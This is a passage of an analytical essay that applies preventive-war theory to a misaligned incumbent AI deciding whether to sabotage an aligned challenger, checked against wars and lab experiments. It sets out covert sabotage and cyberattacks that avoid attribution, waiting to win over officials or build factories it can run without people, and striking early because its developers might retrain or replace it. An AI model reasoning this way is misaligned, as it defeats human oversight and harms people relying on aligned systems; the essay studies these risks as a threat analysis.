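The condition depends only on the value of surprise and the damage from fighting, not on the incumbent's chance p, so the size of the gap between the two AIs makes no difference. If a fight destroys only 2% of the prize, no deal is possible once surprise adds just over 0.01 to a side's chance of winning. Suppose surprise adds 0.015 to either side's chance in the case of the weak challenger above. The incumbent then demands 0.995 × 0.98, or 0.975, and the challenger demands 0.035 × 0.98, or 0.034. These demands add up to slightly more than the whole prize, although the challenger would lose a fight more than 95% of the time even if it struck first. Barnett's case for compromise with a rival of fixed strength therefore also requires that neither side gains much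 from surprise.

In Powell's inequality, the shift in power from not striking first is 2f. His exact condition also includes the discount factor, and the short form above holds only if both sides are very patient. Two AIs that could each attack within hours would be patient enough even if they cared little about the distant future, because almost nobody discounts the next few hours.

Reducing f lessens this danger, for example by making sure that each side could keep running and hit back after a surprise attack. Slowing the challenger's growth has no effect on it.

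### A race between attack and defence

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one superintelligent AI will end up controlling the future or several will share control. In their model, the leading AI needs some time to prepare an attack that would permanently disable its rival. The rival starts later and needs some time to prepare a defence that would stop the attack. The leader wins if it can prepare its attack in less time than the rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to prepare its defence.

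Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. A rival that starts 15 days behind has its defence ready on day 18 and survives, but one that starts 60 days behind does not survive. In another illustration, the leader expects the lag to last months, the attack to take days and the defence to take about half as long as the attack. It assigns a probability of 0.92 to cases in which it is certain to win. These numbers are examples, not estimates, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think attackers may well have the advantage. When both sides spend little on security, an attacker needs only one weakness that the defender has missed. The advantage may pass to the defender once it spends enough to find and fix nearly all of its weaknesses.

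The model implies that an entrenched incumbent loses its chance to attack once the challenger's defence is ready, which may be long before the two are equally strong. Building that defence probably takes a long time, perhaps years, so a challenger that started from nothing would be very exposed. However, its developers can prepare the defence before they launch the challenger.

Whether the leader attacks during its window depends on how badly off a failed attack would leave it. Suppose victory is worth 1 to the leader and peace 0.85. If a failed attack would leave it with 0.80, it should attack whenever its chance of success is above 0.25. If failure would leave it with nothing, it needs a chance above 0.85. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a failed attacker to face a lasting rivalry, and perhaps retaliation or a loss of trade, but not destruction. They therefore expect the leader to attack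 almost whenever it can, unless something adds a substantial penalty. Their assumption seems to fit an early attempt to suppress a small rival better than the war model, in which the loser gets nothing, because a failed attempt would leave the leader's own resources intact.

Two complications favour defence. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead needs protection in case a hidden leader attacks it first. More rivals also make a complete victory harder. If the leader had a 0.92 chance against each of five rivals, and the contests were independent, its chance of beating all five would be about 0.66, and it would have to divide its effort among them. An incumbent that knows it is far ahead of a single challenger has neither reason to hold back. Launching several aligned challengers together would give it the second reason, though the paper warns that more projects would also make it harder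 for people to detect and disable dangerous AIs.

Keeping the AIs unsure of their rank goes against bargaining theory, in which uncertainty about strength is one of the main causes of war. The difference arises because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the AIs won't bargain. They argue that a weaker AI has no reason to make concessions if the leader would still gain by attacking afterwards. In their case the leader's advantage stays the same or grows, so the weaker AI can't trust the leader's promises, whereas in a preventive war the leader can't trust the challenger's.

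Their argument seems too strong if fighting is destructive, because a leader that gets more from a deal than from an attack has no reason to break the deal. Their models leave out the damage a successful attack would do, so in them a deal has no surplus to share. That assumption fits the suppression of a weak rival better than a war between near equals.

### Reasons to wait

The analysis so far assumes that people don't interfere with an attack. In practice the incumbent may depend on them to run chip factories and power plants, and many of them may not know what it wants. Attacking the challenger could reveal the incumbent's aims. If people then cut the incumbent off with probability 0.25, leaving it with nothing, the early strike is worth 0.72 instead of 0.96. In the three-year example, never attacking is worth at most 0.57 to the incumbent, so the probability of being cut off would have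 to exceed 0.41 for never attacking to be better. If the challenger could dictate terms after the shift, that probability would have to exceed 0.60.

A constant risk of exposure is a reason not to attack at all, but not a reason to wait. If the risk were 0.25 in both years, a strike next year would be worth about 0.56, counted from this year, against 0.72 for a strike now. Waiting is better only if the risk falls enough, which in this example means from 0.25 to below 0.02 within a year. It might fall because the incumbent uses the time to win over officials or build factories that it can run without people.

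People might be able to retaliate strongly. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is unlikely to make any state invulnerable to nuclear weapons. Defenders could use decoys, keep systems off networks and find other ways to deliver a weapon, and no attacker could test a disarming strike in realistic conditions. Fearon is writing about states, but his argument may also apply to an incumbent AI. If its data centres were in known places, it could not be sure of surviving if it openly attacked a nuclear-armed country's most important AI project.

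This threat does much less to deter quiet attacks. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, points out that a large physical strike would be obvious, but whoever carried out a cyberattack or an act of sabotage might stay hidden, and an unidentified attacker is hard to punish. Quiet methods are probably all the incumbent needs against a small challenger. Fear of retaliation should therefore restrain the incumbent less when the challenger is small, which is also when an attack is easiest.

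Waiting might also let the incumbent seize better chip designs or scientific discoveries that the challenger makes in the meantime. In the three-year example, waiting a year would be worthwhile only if the challenger's work enlarged the whole future prize by more than about a third, because the terms of a strike would worsen so much in that time. If the terms stayed the same, even a small gain would justify waiting. If the incumbent is unsure whether the challenger will overtake it, it would also learn this by waiting.

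Waiting is too risky for some incumbents even if their odds of winning are improving, because their developers might retrain them to have different aims or replace them. Such an incumbent has to weigh the yearly improvement in its odds against the yearly risk of losing its aims or its position, and it may attack while its odds are still poor. A well-entrenched incumbent has less to fear from its developers, but the challenger may be its most likely replacement.

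### Threatening sabotage

The incumbent could also threaten to disable the challenger without doing so immediately. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a similar arrangement between states, in which any state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligent AI would have to expect its rivals to disable the project before it was finished. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. In their view it is already the default, because large data centres are conspicuous and hard to protect. They estimate that building one underground would take three to five times as long as an ordinary build, and rivals could sabotage construction.

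Possible responses escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes and wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep any conflict from escalating far. They suggest that rivals make clear in advance what would provoke them, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from ordinary commercial services. AI inspectors might eventually protect a site's secrets by reporting only whether it complied.

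Between two AIs, such a threat would have to be conditional. The incumbent would leave the challenger alone below some agreed level of capability and disable it if it exceeded that level. If the incumbent were confident that it could carry out the threat as easily next year as this year, it would have no need to act now. The arrangement works only while the challenger remains vulnerable, and it gives a misaligned system a permanent veto over the growth of an aligned one.

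Defences are dangerous for the challenger while it is still building them. Once finished, they take away the advantage of surprise and make an attack less worthwhile, so the incumbent has a reason to strike before they are complete. Hendrycks and colleagues see the same problem between states, where even rumours that a rival was fortifying its data centres could cause alarm. They recommend agreements not to fortify, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. People who wanted the challenger to stop depending on the incumbent's goodwill could not accept such an agreement for long.

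Critics doubt that the threats would deter states. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that deterrence would work only if every major power took superintelligence seriously, knew that at least one rival did too, and expected that rival to attack successfully or escalate to total war. He notes that states have rarely carried out preventive strikes, and that North Korea built nuclear weapons after correctly betting that nobody would stop it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that the threat works only if the main decision-makers already believe in it. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* supports these doubts by noting that influential people in China seem more sceptical than those in the United States that current language models will lead to superintelligence.

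These objections are somewhat weaker when both parties are AIs. An incumbent that could do the calculations above would not need convincing that a more capable rival mattered, and we can infer little about what it would do from the caution of human governments. If people control the challenger's growth, though, they have to believe the threat too, and they might ignore a warning that the challenger took seriously.

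AIs, like states, can have difficulty seeing what a rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that deterrence requires reliably observing a rival's progress, and that this is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. An incumbent that threatens to attack only if the challenger crosses a certain line must be able to tell whether it has. Otherwise, the incumbent might attack a challenger that was keeping to the deal.

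Sabotage might also achieve too little. Mowshowitz isn't confident that it could delay a well-defended project even by months, and asks what such a delay would be worth. In the running example, each year the shift was delayed would let the incumbent keep all of that year's income instead of 0.52 of it. That is worth about 0.023 of the whole future, and a three-month delay about 0.006. An incumbent would therefore sacrifice very little for one delay, but if each delay required little sacrifice, it might repeat them indefinitely, which would affect the challenger much as a successful strike would. Repetition would also give people more chances to find out who was responsible. *Against racing to AGI* adds that sabotage could escalate, and that a standoff lasting several years might make advanced AI systems more likely to be misaligned, since each side would want systems that strongly favoured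 it and could police its rivals.

In reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage a dangerous project whether or not anyone recommended it, so the useful task is to make those threats stable. The same seems true of an incumbent AI, which has a motive to attack whether or not anyone designs a system of deterrence around it. If its threat is clear, the challenger at least knows what would provoke an attack.

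Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues sorts the ways to prevent an attack into making it likely to fail, threatening to punish it, and offering rewards that make peace more attractive than attacking. A weak challenger can do little to punish a strike and has little to offer beyond promises about what it will do when it is strong, so at this stage it depends on people for protection. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient instead of relying on winning the race or slowing it down. Similar resilience for the challenger would lower the odds that a strike succeeds. In the early example, with 2% damage, the incumbent would prefer the best peace it could hope for only if a strike had less than about a 58% chance of success.

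## Estimating whether the challenger will overtake

The running example assumes that the challenger's chance of winning a war rises from 0.1 to 0.6. In practice, the incumbent and anyone trying to predict whether it will attack would have to estimate the rise. The estimate depends on how fast the challenger grows relative to the incumbent.

To turn growth into odds, suppose that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. The real relationship is surely messier, but this one gives a sense of scale. An incumbent with nine times the challenger's effective compute wins with probability 0.9. To raise its own chance to 0.6, the challenger needs 1.5 times the incumbent's effective compute, so the ratio of its effective compute to the incumbent's must grow by a factor of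 13.5. A rise of about 0.27 in the challenger's chance within a year, enough to rule out every peaceful deal, requires that ratio to grow only about fivefold.

### Where relative growth would come from

A weaker developer can gain on a stronger one by using its compute more efficiently. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, concludes that this probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, which is roughly what Chinese companies such as MiniMax and Zhipu AI face. An improvement narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, and most improvements help both.

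The follower could invent better algorithms, since scarce compute pushes smaller companies to be efficient and try risky ideas. But most compute spending at AI companies goes on experiments, so the leader can test more ideas, and some innovations help more at larger scale. The follower could also copy the leader. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But even a company that knew at once how a new model worked might need three months to train its own, and leaders copy followers too.

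Distillation, or training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, looks more promising. Epoch AI guesses that it can multiply a follower's effective compute several times. On the odds above, a fourfold gain would raise the challenger's chance from 0.1 to 0.31, which is slightly too small a rise to cause war even if it came suddenly. The gain shrinks when the new model is much smaller than its teacher. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition exam, while models distilled from it scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. To prevent distillation, an incumbent AI worried about a rival would presumably keep its best models to itself, though it would lose the income and influence it gets from letting people use them.

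Compute matters most on this account, and human backing is the challenger's best way of getting it. Governments could assign it chips and electricity, and several companies could pool their research to improve it. People could also transfer compute from the incumbent. Moving a third of the incumbent's effective compute to the challenger would shift the balance from 9:1 to 6:4 and immediately raise the challenger's chance from 0.1 to 0.4, which is enough to provoke an attack if the incumbent saw it coming. But the incumbent can use its own human supporters to block such a transfer, and people may not know which system deserves their support.

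The incumbent would be growing too. If the challenger's effective compute tripled every year while the incumbent's doubled, the challenger would need about six and a half years to reach a chance of 0.6. The incumbent would then have reason to attack, because in the running example even a ten-year rise is too fast for a deal to survive. If the incumbent invested enough of its wealth in chips and research to hold the challenger's relative gain to 20% a year, the rise would take about fourteen years. A deal could then survive, as long as the incumbent got the best possible terms.

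An incumbent with most of the world's compute can also run more copies of itself on AI research. Epoch AI expects this to widen the gap between companies even if their relative compute stays the same. In April 2026, it thought the effect was perhaps noticeable and would probably become much larger within a few years.

### The incumbent's own successor problem

The incumbent can copy itself without changing its aims, but a stronger successor might not share them. In building one, the incumbent would face the same difficulty that Goldstein describes for people aligning AI. Developers reward certain behaviour in training rather than installing goals directly, and the AI learns goals from those rewards, so a badly chosen reward can teach it the wrong goal. Even a goal that fits in training can lead to unexpected behaviour in new situations.

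A misaligned incumbent that trained its successor this way would face the same problem people do, because the successor might have entirely different aims and would be more capable than the incumbent. An incumbent that understood this might refuse to build a successor, and a challenger whose developers were still improving it would then catch up sooner.

An incumbent that couldn't solve its alignment problem would also have a stronger reason to attack than one that could. Suppose a successor would keep the incumbent's side at 0.9 forever, making peace worth up to 0.92, but might instead have other aims and leave the incumbent with nothing. A strike is worth 0.72, so building the successor is better only if the incumbent thinks the risk of losing control of it is below about 22%.

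It is hard to say how serious the problem would be for the incumbent. The incumbent might be able to change copies of itself a little at a time and have the unchanged copies check the results. Its aims might be simpler than people's, or it might accept a successor that only roughly shared its aims. The challenger's developers also have to keep each new version aligned, which takes time to do carefully. If the problem slowed both sides equally, the odds would stay the same and the incumbent would have less reason to attack. The incumbent can also keep adding chips and copies without building a successor.

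### How closely followers trail leaders now

The best available measurements of catching up compare AI companies. Many of them concern open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag grows to six months if the open-weight model's estimated score must be higher than the leading model's. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

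Skill at cyberattacks is closer to what would matter in a fight. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It did about as well as a closed model from February on narrow cyber tasks, and about as well as one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in its earlier internal tests. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February on cyber skills, and one from December 2025 overall. In October 2026, a summary on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cyber.

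These figures probably understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and leading companies don't always release their most capable models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the true gap is almost twice the one measured on public benchmarks.

These followers are staying close without overtaking. Since 2023 every model at the frontier of the Capabilities Index has come from the United States, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. If a challenger always stayed seven months behind, there would be no large shift in power unless a lag of that length came to matter less. The measurements alone therefore give little reason to expect overtaking, but they do show that a developer with much less compute can remain within months of the leader.

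An entrenched AI would be much harder to catch up with than today's leading companies. Their followers can buy access to leading models, read published research and hire people from the leaders, and they don't have their data centres bombed. An incumbent AI could withhold its outputs, buy up chips and sabotage a rival's training. The benchmarks also measure the quality of a single model, but a conflict would also depend on how many copies each side could run and which factories and officials it controlled. On the other hand, the challenger might not resemble a small company, because the developers with the most compute might build it.

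### Whether a lead gives decisive power

Even if the challenger overtakes in capability, the incumbent has to guess how much this changes the odds of a fight. Oscar Delaney, who writes on AI policy, considers the same question for states in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* He argues that a country that alone developed artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, would have a better than even chance of a decisive strategic advantage. Other countries could then no longer constrain it or hold it to earlier treaties. It might outgrow the rest of the world, invent new weapons, or find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces before they could retaliate.

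One reader who had looked into the question for some time put the chance below 10%. The reader argued that almost none of the proposed military uses of ASI would reliably stop a nuclear power from retaliating, and that drone swarms can be defended against. The reader also thought it would be very hard for an AI to become better than the best human hackers. That point looks weaker now, since AISI reports that two models in April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. Another reader expected ASI to appear mostly as a harmless commercial product, with military uses spreading slowly, as they did with computers.

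The difference between these estimates could decide whether the incumbent attacks. Suppose that overtaking would raise the challenger's chance from 0.1 to 0.95 if a lead in AI is decisive, and to 0.3 if it isn't. With the best terms, an incumbent certain of being overtaken would attack only if it put the probability of a decisive lead above about 10%. If it shared the reader's view, it would wait. If it put the probability at 50%, it would attack once it thought overtaking was more likely than not.

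An incumbent that already had decisive power would probably not let a challenger get started. If the two coexist, either the incumbent's lead is not decisive or something else restrains it. A lead might still become decisive at a higher level of capability, and the incumbent would have to consider that.

### Attacking on suspicion

Now suppose that the incumbent doesn't know whether the challenger will rise at all. This year it concedes 0.08 of the pot, as much as the challenger could expect from a war. Next year it learns whether the challenger's chance has risen to 0.6 or will stay at 0.1 for good. With the best terms available, it keeps 0.52 of every later pot if the challenger has risen and 0.92 if not. If q is the probability of a rise, peace is worth

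0.05 × 0.92 + 0.95 × [0.52q + 0.92(1 − q)] = 0.92 − 0.38q.

A strike is worth 0.72, so the incumbent attacks only if q, the probability of a 0.5 rise, is above about 0.53. At that probability the average rise is about 0.26, which is close to the threshold for a certain rise. The inefficiency condition therefore still works when the rise is uncertain, if we use the average rise.

As before, terms less favourable to the incumbent make war more likely. If the two sides always split what peace saves, the incumbent attacks once q passes about 0.26. If the challenger always dictates terms, the incumbent never gets more than 0.72 from a deal and attacks if there is any chance of a rise.

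The threshold is also much lower if the danger persists. Suppose a challenger that hasn't yet risen has the same chance of rising every year. The incumbent then attacks if that chance is above about 5%, even if it is offered the best terms. Waiting a year gets it only a slightly better deal than war for that year, and it runs the same risk again the next. An incumbent that could count on a year's warning would not have this reason to attack early.

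### When growth is the challenger's choice

These examples treat the challenger's rise as a matter of chance. Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power between states come from military investments that a state decides to make. The threat of a preventive war can therefore discourage the investment. If everyone can see what the rising state is doing, it knows that a large build-up would provoke an attack, so it doesn't start building, and peace prevails. As Monteiro puts it in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, preventive war in such cases requires uncertainty. A state that can invest in secret may try to present its rival with a finished build-up, and a rival that expects this may attack without conclusive evidence of a build-up.

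The same logic applies to a challenger that could hold back. If the incumbent could watch it perfectly, the challenger would do best to stay at 0.1, because the incumbent would attack if it grew. There would be no war, but the misaligned incumbent could keep up to 0.92 of everything for as long as its threat to attack remained credible.

Secrecy leads to a worse result. Suppose the challenger can secretly grow to 0.6 at a loss to itself equal to a tenth of the prize, and the incumbent must decide whether to strike without knowing if the challenger has grown. If the incumbent never attacked, the challenger would grow, but if the challenger always grew, the incumbent would always attack, so neither can be predictable. In the only stable outcome, the challenger grows with probability 0.53, which leaves the incumbent indifferent between peace and a strike. The incumbent attacks with probability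 0.74, which makes secret growth just barely worth trying. About 47% of its attacks would then hit a challenger that had held back.

These mistakes are more common when attacks are less destructive. If a war destroyed a tenth of the prize instead of a fifth, the incumbent would need less suspicion to attack, so the challenger would grow with probability only 0.23. More than three-quarters of the attacks would then hit a challenger that wasn't growing.

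The challenger would not control all of its own growth. Its developers might decide to train a stronger version, or a discovery elsewhere might improve every AI at once. A challenger that promised restraint would then be held responsible for what other people did. Even if it could control its growth, it might have trouble showing this. Delaney notes that satellite images can reveal a data centre's capacity, but that it is much harder to tell what algorithms are running inside, especially once developers stop releasing their best models. An increase in chips would therefore be easier to see than an increase in efficiency, and a challenger whose progress came mainly from software would be suspected of growing even when it wasn't.

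### Measuring an AI's strength

Goldstein gives several reasons why the parties to a war between AIs and people would struggle to estimate the odds, and most also apply to a war between two AIs. No formula turns a benchmark score into a chance of winning. The fighting might be over information and control of networks, which has almost no precedent. Researchers can't read an AI's plans from its internal workings, and an AI that behaves predictably in tests may behave differently in new conditions.

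Other reasons why people and AIs might assess a conflict differently apply less between two AIs. People and AIs differ in what can hurt them, how fast they decide and perhaps how they weigh evidence, whereas two AIs trained by similar methods on similar text might assess a conflict in much the same way. If the incumbent obtained the challenger's parameters, it could run a copy and test it directly. But people may control when the challenger fights, and Goldstein expects many people to be overconfident because they will keep thinking of AIs as obedient tools. Officials who thought this way about the incumbent might reject a deal that the challenger would take.

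Weak evidence can be enough to cause an attack. Suppose the incumbent thinks there is a 30% chance that the challenger is about to rise. It then sees electricity use jump at the challenger's data centres. Such a jump would happen in 80% of cases where the challenger is about to rise and 20% of cases where it isn't. The incumbent should now put the chance of a rise at 63%, which is above the 53% threshold, so it attacks. About 37% of the attacks that followed such a jump would be mistakes.

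Uncertainty also makes bluffing more useful. Delaney recounts that the Soviet Union reportedly had the same aircraft circle back over its military parades to make its air force look larger. But the challenger wants to look strong now, so that an attack seems less likely to succeed, and also unlikely to become stronger. The incumbent knows this and will put little trust in poor test results, since the challenger could have failed deliberately. Delaney thinks more transparency would probably reduce the chance of war, but warns that a country might be more alarmed once it learned how advanced its rival was.

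Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that under the most general rationalist explanation of war, theory can't determine when a war will start. The two sides will already have adjusted their demands to any facts that they and outside observers can all see, so the cause of war must be something observers can't see. This argument is strongest for wars that begin with a misjudgement. A large and foreseeable power shift can cause a war even when everyone has the same information, so outside observers have a better chance of predicting that kind of war.

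### What the incumbent thinks the challenger wants

An incumbent that expects to be overtaken may still be unsure how the challenger would treat it. Suppose it is certain that the challenger's chance of winning a war will rise to 0.6, but thinks the challenger might be generous and leave it 0.85 of every later pot instead of 0.52. The incumbent then prefers peace if it thinks the probability of generosity is above about 56%. It can learn very little from the challenger's claim to be generous, because a challenger that meant to take everything would also claim this.

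*Hedging for Better Bets*, an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, models a declining state that doesn't know whether its interests conflict with those of a rising one. The declining state may learn more from limited containment, which stops short of war, than from full cooperation. Under full cooperation, a hostile riser has every reason to act friendly until it is strong. Under limited containment it gains less by pretending, so friendly behaviour is better evidence of friendly aims. This evidence is enough to avert preventive war even when the power shift is large. In this model, preventive war is rational only when the declining state knows that the riser's goals are incompatible with its own.

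An incumbent AI could hedge in the same way by restricting the challenger's supply of chips and watching how it responded. But doubt about intentions is likely to protect this challenger less than it protects many rising states. The incumbent knows that its own aims conflict with people's, and the challenger's developers will probably have announced that they built it to serve people. An honest challenger will confirm this when asked. The incumbent could then hope for generosity only if the challenger's aims gave it a reason to leave resources with a system whose aims it opposed.

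## Checking the theory against wars, laboratory games and AI behaviour

The incumbent in these models calculates perfectly and attacks whenever it values a strike more than peace. Real decision-makers have often faced similar choices, so we can compare their actions with the theory's predictions. Governments face the highest stakes, but researchers can control the conditions only in experiments with students or AI models.

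### How often declining powers attack

Levy's *Preventive War* describes the preventive motive as "better now than later" and notes that historians find this reasoning in many decisions for war. Such accounts show that leaders talked this way, but leaders who want a war for other reasons also have cause to claim that time is against them. Histories of wars also leave out the cases where leaders reasoned the same way but did not go to war.

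The best-known count of wars between rising and ruling powers comes from the political scientist Graham Allison, who named the danger the Thucydides Trap after the ancient Greek historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports that he examined 16 modern cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one and found that 12 ended in war. That rate overstates the chance that a declining power will attack, because historians are more likely to notice a rivalry that became dangerous than one that faded, and because the count includes wars that the rising side started. Allison doesn't think that war between the United States and China is inevitable.

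The First World War illustrates the problem with such counts. In the usual account, a rising Germany threatened a declining Britain, but Britain did not attack Germany to stop its rise. Germany's own preventive motive, as Fearon describes it, concerned Russia. The same war can therefore support Allison's pattern through one pair of countries and the theory of preventive war through another.

Statistical studies can include the peaceful cases, but they require data on how strong leaders expected their rivals to become, which is hard to measure. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Bell and Johnson built a model that predicts each state's future power, and used its predictions in place of leaders' expectations. They found that other states were more likely to start a war against a state whose predicted chance of winning a future war had risen.

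The theory predicts this result, but the result doesn't test for the sharp threshold in Powell's inefficiency condition, because it would look the same if risk rose steadily with the size of the shift in power. Growing states may also provoke attacks in other ways, such as by making more demands on their neighbours.

Large, rapid shifts in power are also scarce in the historical record. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes economic shifts of this kind between states as exceedingly rare. A challenger AI whose effective compute tripled every year would grow far faster than any national economy, so most evidence about states comes from much slower shifts than the ones that matter here.

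### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The closest historical parallel to a strike on a challenger's data centres may be an attack on a nuclear programme. A bomb would abruptly change the balance of power, the facilities are hard to replace, and a raid can destroy them without a full war. Under the model, attacks should be common because the shift in power is large and the damage from an attack is small.

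Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons, and calls such attacks relatively rare. Some, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, took place during wars that had begun for other reasons. But Fuhrmann adds that governments have seriously considered using force on a number of other occasions.

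Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, used statistical analysis to study why some nuclear programmes are attacked and others aren't. Their data cover every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear infrastructure or seriously considered it. States were more likely to do so if they had previously fought a violent conflict with the state seeking the bomb, if that state was highly autocratic, or if the two states' foreign policies diverged widely. In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for earlier violent conflict, 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. This confirms the calculation but doesn't test the theory on new cases.

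The data combine attacks with serious consideration of attacks, so the results are better evidence of which states were tempted to attack than of which ones did. Two of the three conditions carry over easily to AIs. The incumbent and the challenger have conflicting aims by definition, and if either has already sabotaged the other, they also have a violent history.

Fuhrmann and Kreps also find that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deterred states from attacking. States accepted major consequences if they thought a particular country's bomb would be a serious threat. This is evidence against the hope that the threat of human retaliation would restrain an incumbent AI. But the states under attack did not yet have nuclear weapons, so their retaliation would have been much weaker than the retaliation a nuclear-armed country could threaten on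 the challenger's behalf.

### Cases of attack and restraint

Germany in 1914 was in a similar position to the incumbent AI. Its military leaders expected Russia to complete a large rearmament programme by about 1917, and in 1912 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had told the Kaiser that war was inevitable and the sooner it came the better. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor in 1914, later conceded that the war had in a certain sense been preventive.

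Historians disagree about how much this explains. Fritz Fischer put more weight on German ambitions to dominate Europe, while others emphasise Austria-Hungary's quarrel with Serbia or mistaken hopes that Britain would stay out. In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2014) doubt that misjudgement fully explains the war, because both sides soon learned from trench warfare that they could not win quickly, yet fought on for years. They suggest that each side was hoping for dominance that would last far into the future.

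Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq fits the theory's conditions better. On 7 June, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it had started operating. Israel lost no aircraft, and Iraq, which was fighting Iran, could do little in return. With so little at risk, attacking would be rational in the model even to prevent quite a small expected shift in power.

Critics and defenders disagree about whether the strike achieved its purpose. Kreps and Fuhrmann cite several of the critics in *Attacking the Atom*. Richard Betts argued that there was no evidence that the strike had delayed Iraq's weapons programme and that it might even have accelerated it. Dan Reiter pointed out that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs. After the strike, Iraq put far more people and money into enriching uranium in secret. Defenders reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it went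 to war in 1991. Similarly, a successful strike on an AI challenger's visible data centres might drive its developers into hiding, leaving the incumbent with a rival that it can no longer observe. An incumbent that foresaw this would value the strike less.

The United States had the same motive in the late 1940s and did not act on it. It was the only nuclear power until the Soviet test of August 1949, and American officials knew that their monopoly would end. Some officers wanted to attack first. NSC-68, a policy paper written for President Truman in 1950, rejected the idea.

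One explanation for why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union is that a preventive war would have gone badly. The American arsenal was small at first, and planners expected the Soviet army to overrun western Europe in reply. An attack that might not succeed and would bring enormous losses fails Powell's test, so if this explanation is right, the theory correctly predicts peace. The other explanation is moral. NSC-68 argued that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and Truman publicly condemned preventive war. Neither explanation gives much reason to expect restraint from a misaligned incumbent that could disable a small rival with little loss to itself.

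Britain's acceptance of American primacy is the most hopeful of these cases. From the 1890s, Britain gave way to the United States in a series of disputes, including those over Venezuela's boundary, control of a future Central American canal and the border between Alaska and Canada. It also withdrew most of its naval strength from the region. Some scholars credit the two countries' shared language and political institutions, which would mean Britain yielded because it expected to live tolerably under American primacy. An incumbent AI whose aims conflicted with its rival's could not expect that. Others point out that Britain needed its ships nearer home to face Germany and could not have defended Canada, which suggests it yielded because a war would probably have failed. An incumbent AI far stronger than its challenger would probably win.

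Leaders may also decline to attack because they care more about the present than the future. Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* cites work on Britain and France in the 1930s by Ripsman and Levy, who argue that political leaders, especially democratic ones, tend to have short time horizons, which makes them less willing to fight now over a future threat. Even Bismarck, who once said that no government would let its enemy choose the moment for an inevitable war, later compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death". If short horizons explain much of the restraint in the historical record, it understates the danger from a patient AI.

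Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is harder to classify. Ukraine's army had improved with Western training and weapons since 2014, and its ties with NATO had grown closer, so Russia had some reason to think that waiting would weaken its position. But Russian leaders also seem to have expected to win within days, which suggests misjudgement, and President Putin had published an essay denying that Ukrainians were a separate people. Those two factors might have led Russia to invade even without a preventive motive.

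The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 is a clearer case of preventive war against a state that wasn't arming, because the nuclear, chemical and biological programmes the invaders cited did not exist. Monteiro expects this kind of mistake when a state might be arming in secret.

### Laboratory tests of the commitment problem

In a laboratory, researchers can choose the odds, the losses and the size of the shift, and tell both players everything. Tingley did this in an experiment published in 2011. Pairs of anonymous students divided a resource worth one dollar in each round. One proposed a division, and the other could accept or reject it. A rejection led to a lottery for the whole resource in that round and every later one, and each player lost 20 cents. The proposer had a 0.3 chance of winning the lottery in the first round and a 0.7 chance from the second round on, so the responder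 was the declining side.

The experiment represented the discount factor as the chance that a pair would play another round, which a computer decided at random after each round. That chance was 0.3 for 36 students and 0.7 for another 36. At 0.7, fighting at once was worth about $2.13 on average to the responder, while the best possible peace was worth only $1.56, so the responder should have rejected every first offer. At 0.3, the responder should have accepted any first offer of at least 73 cents.

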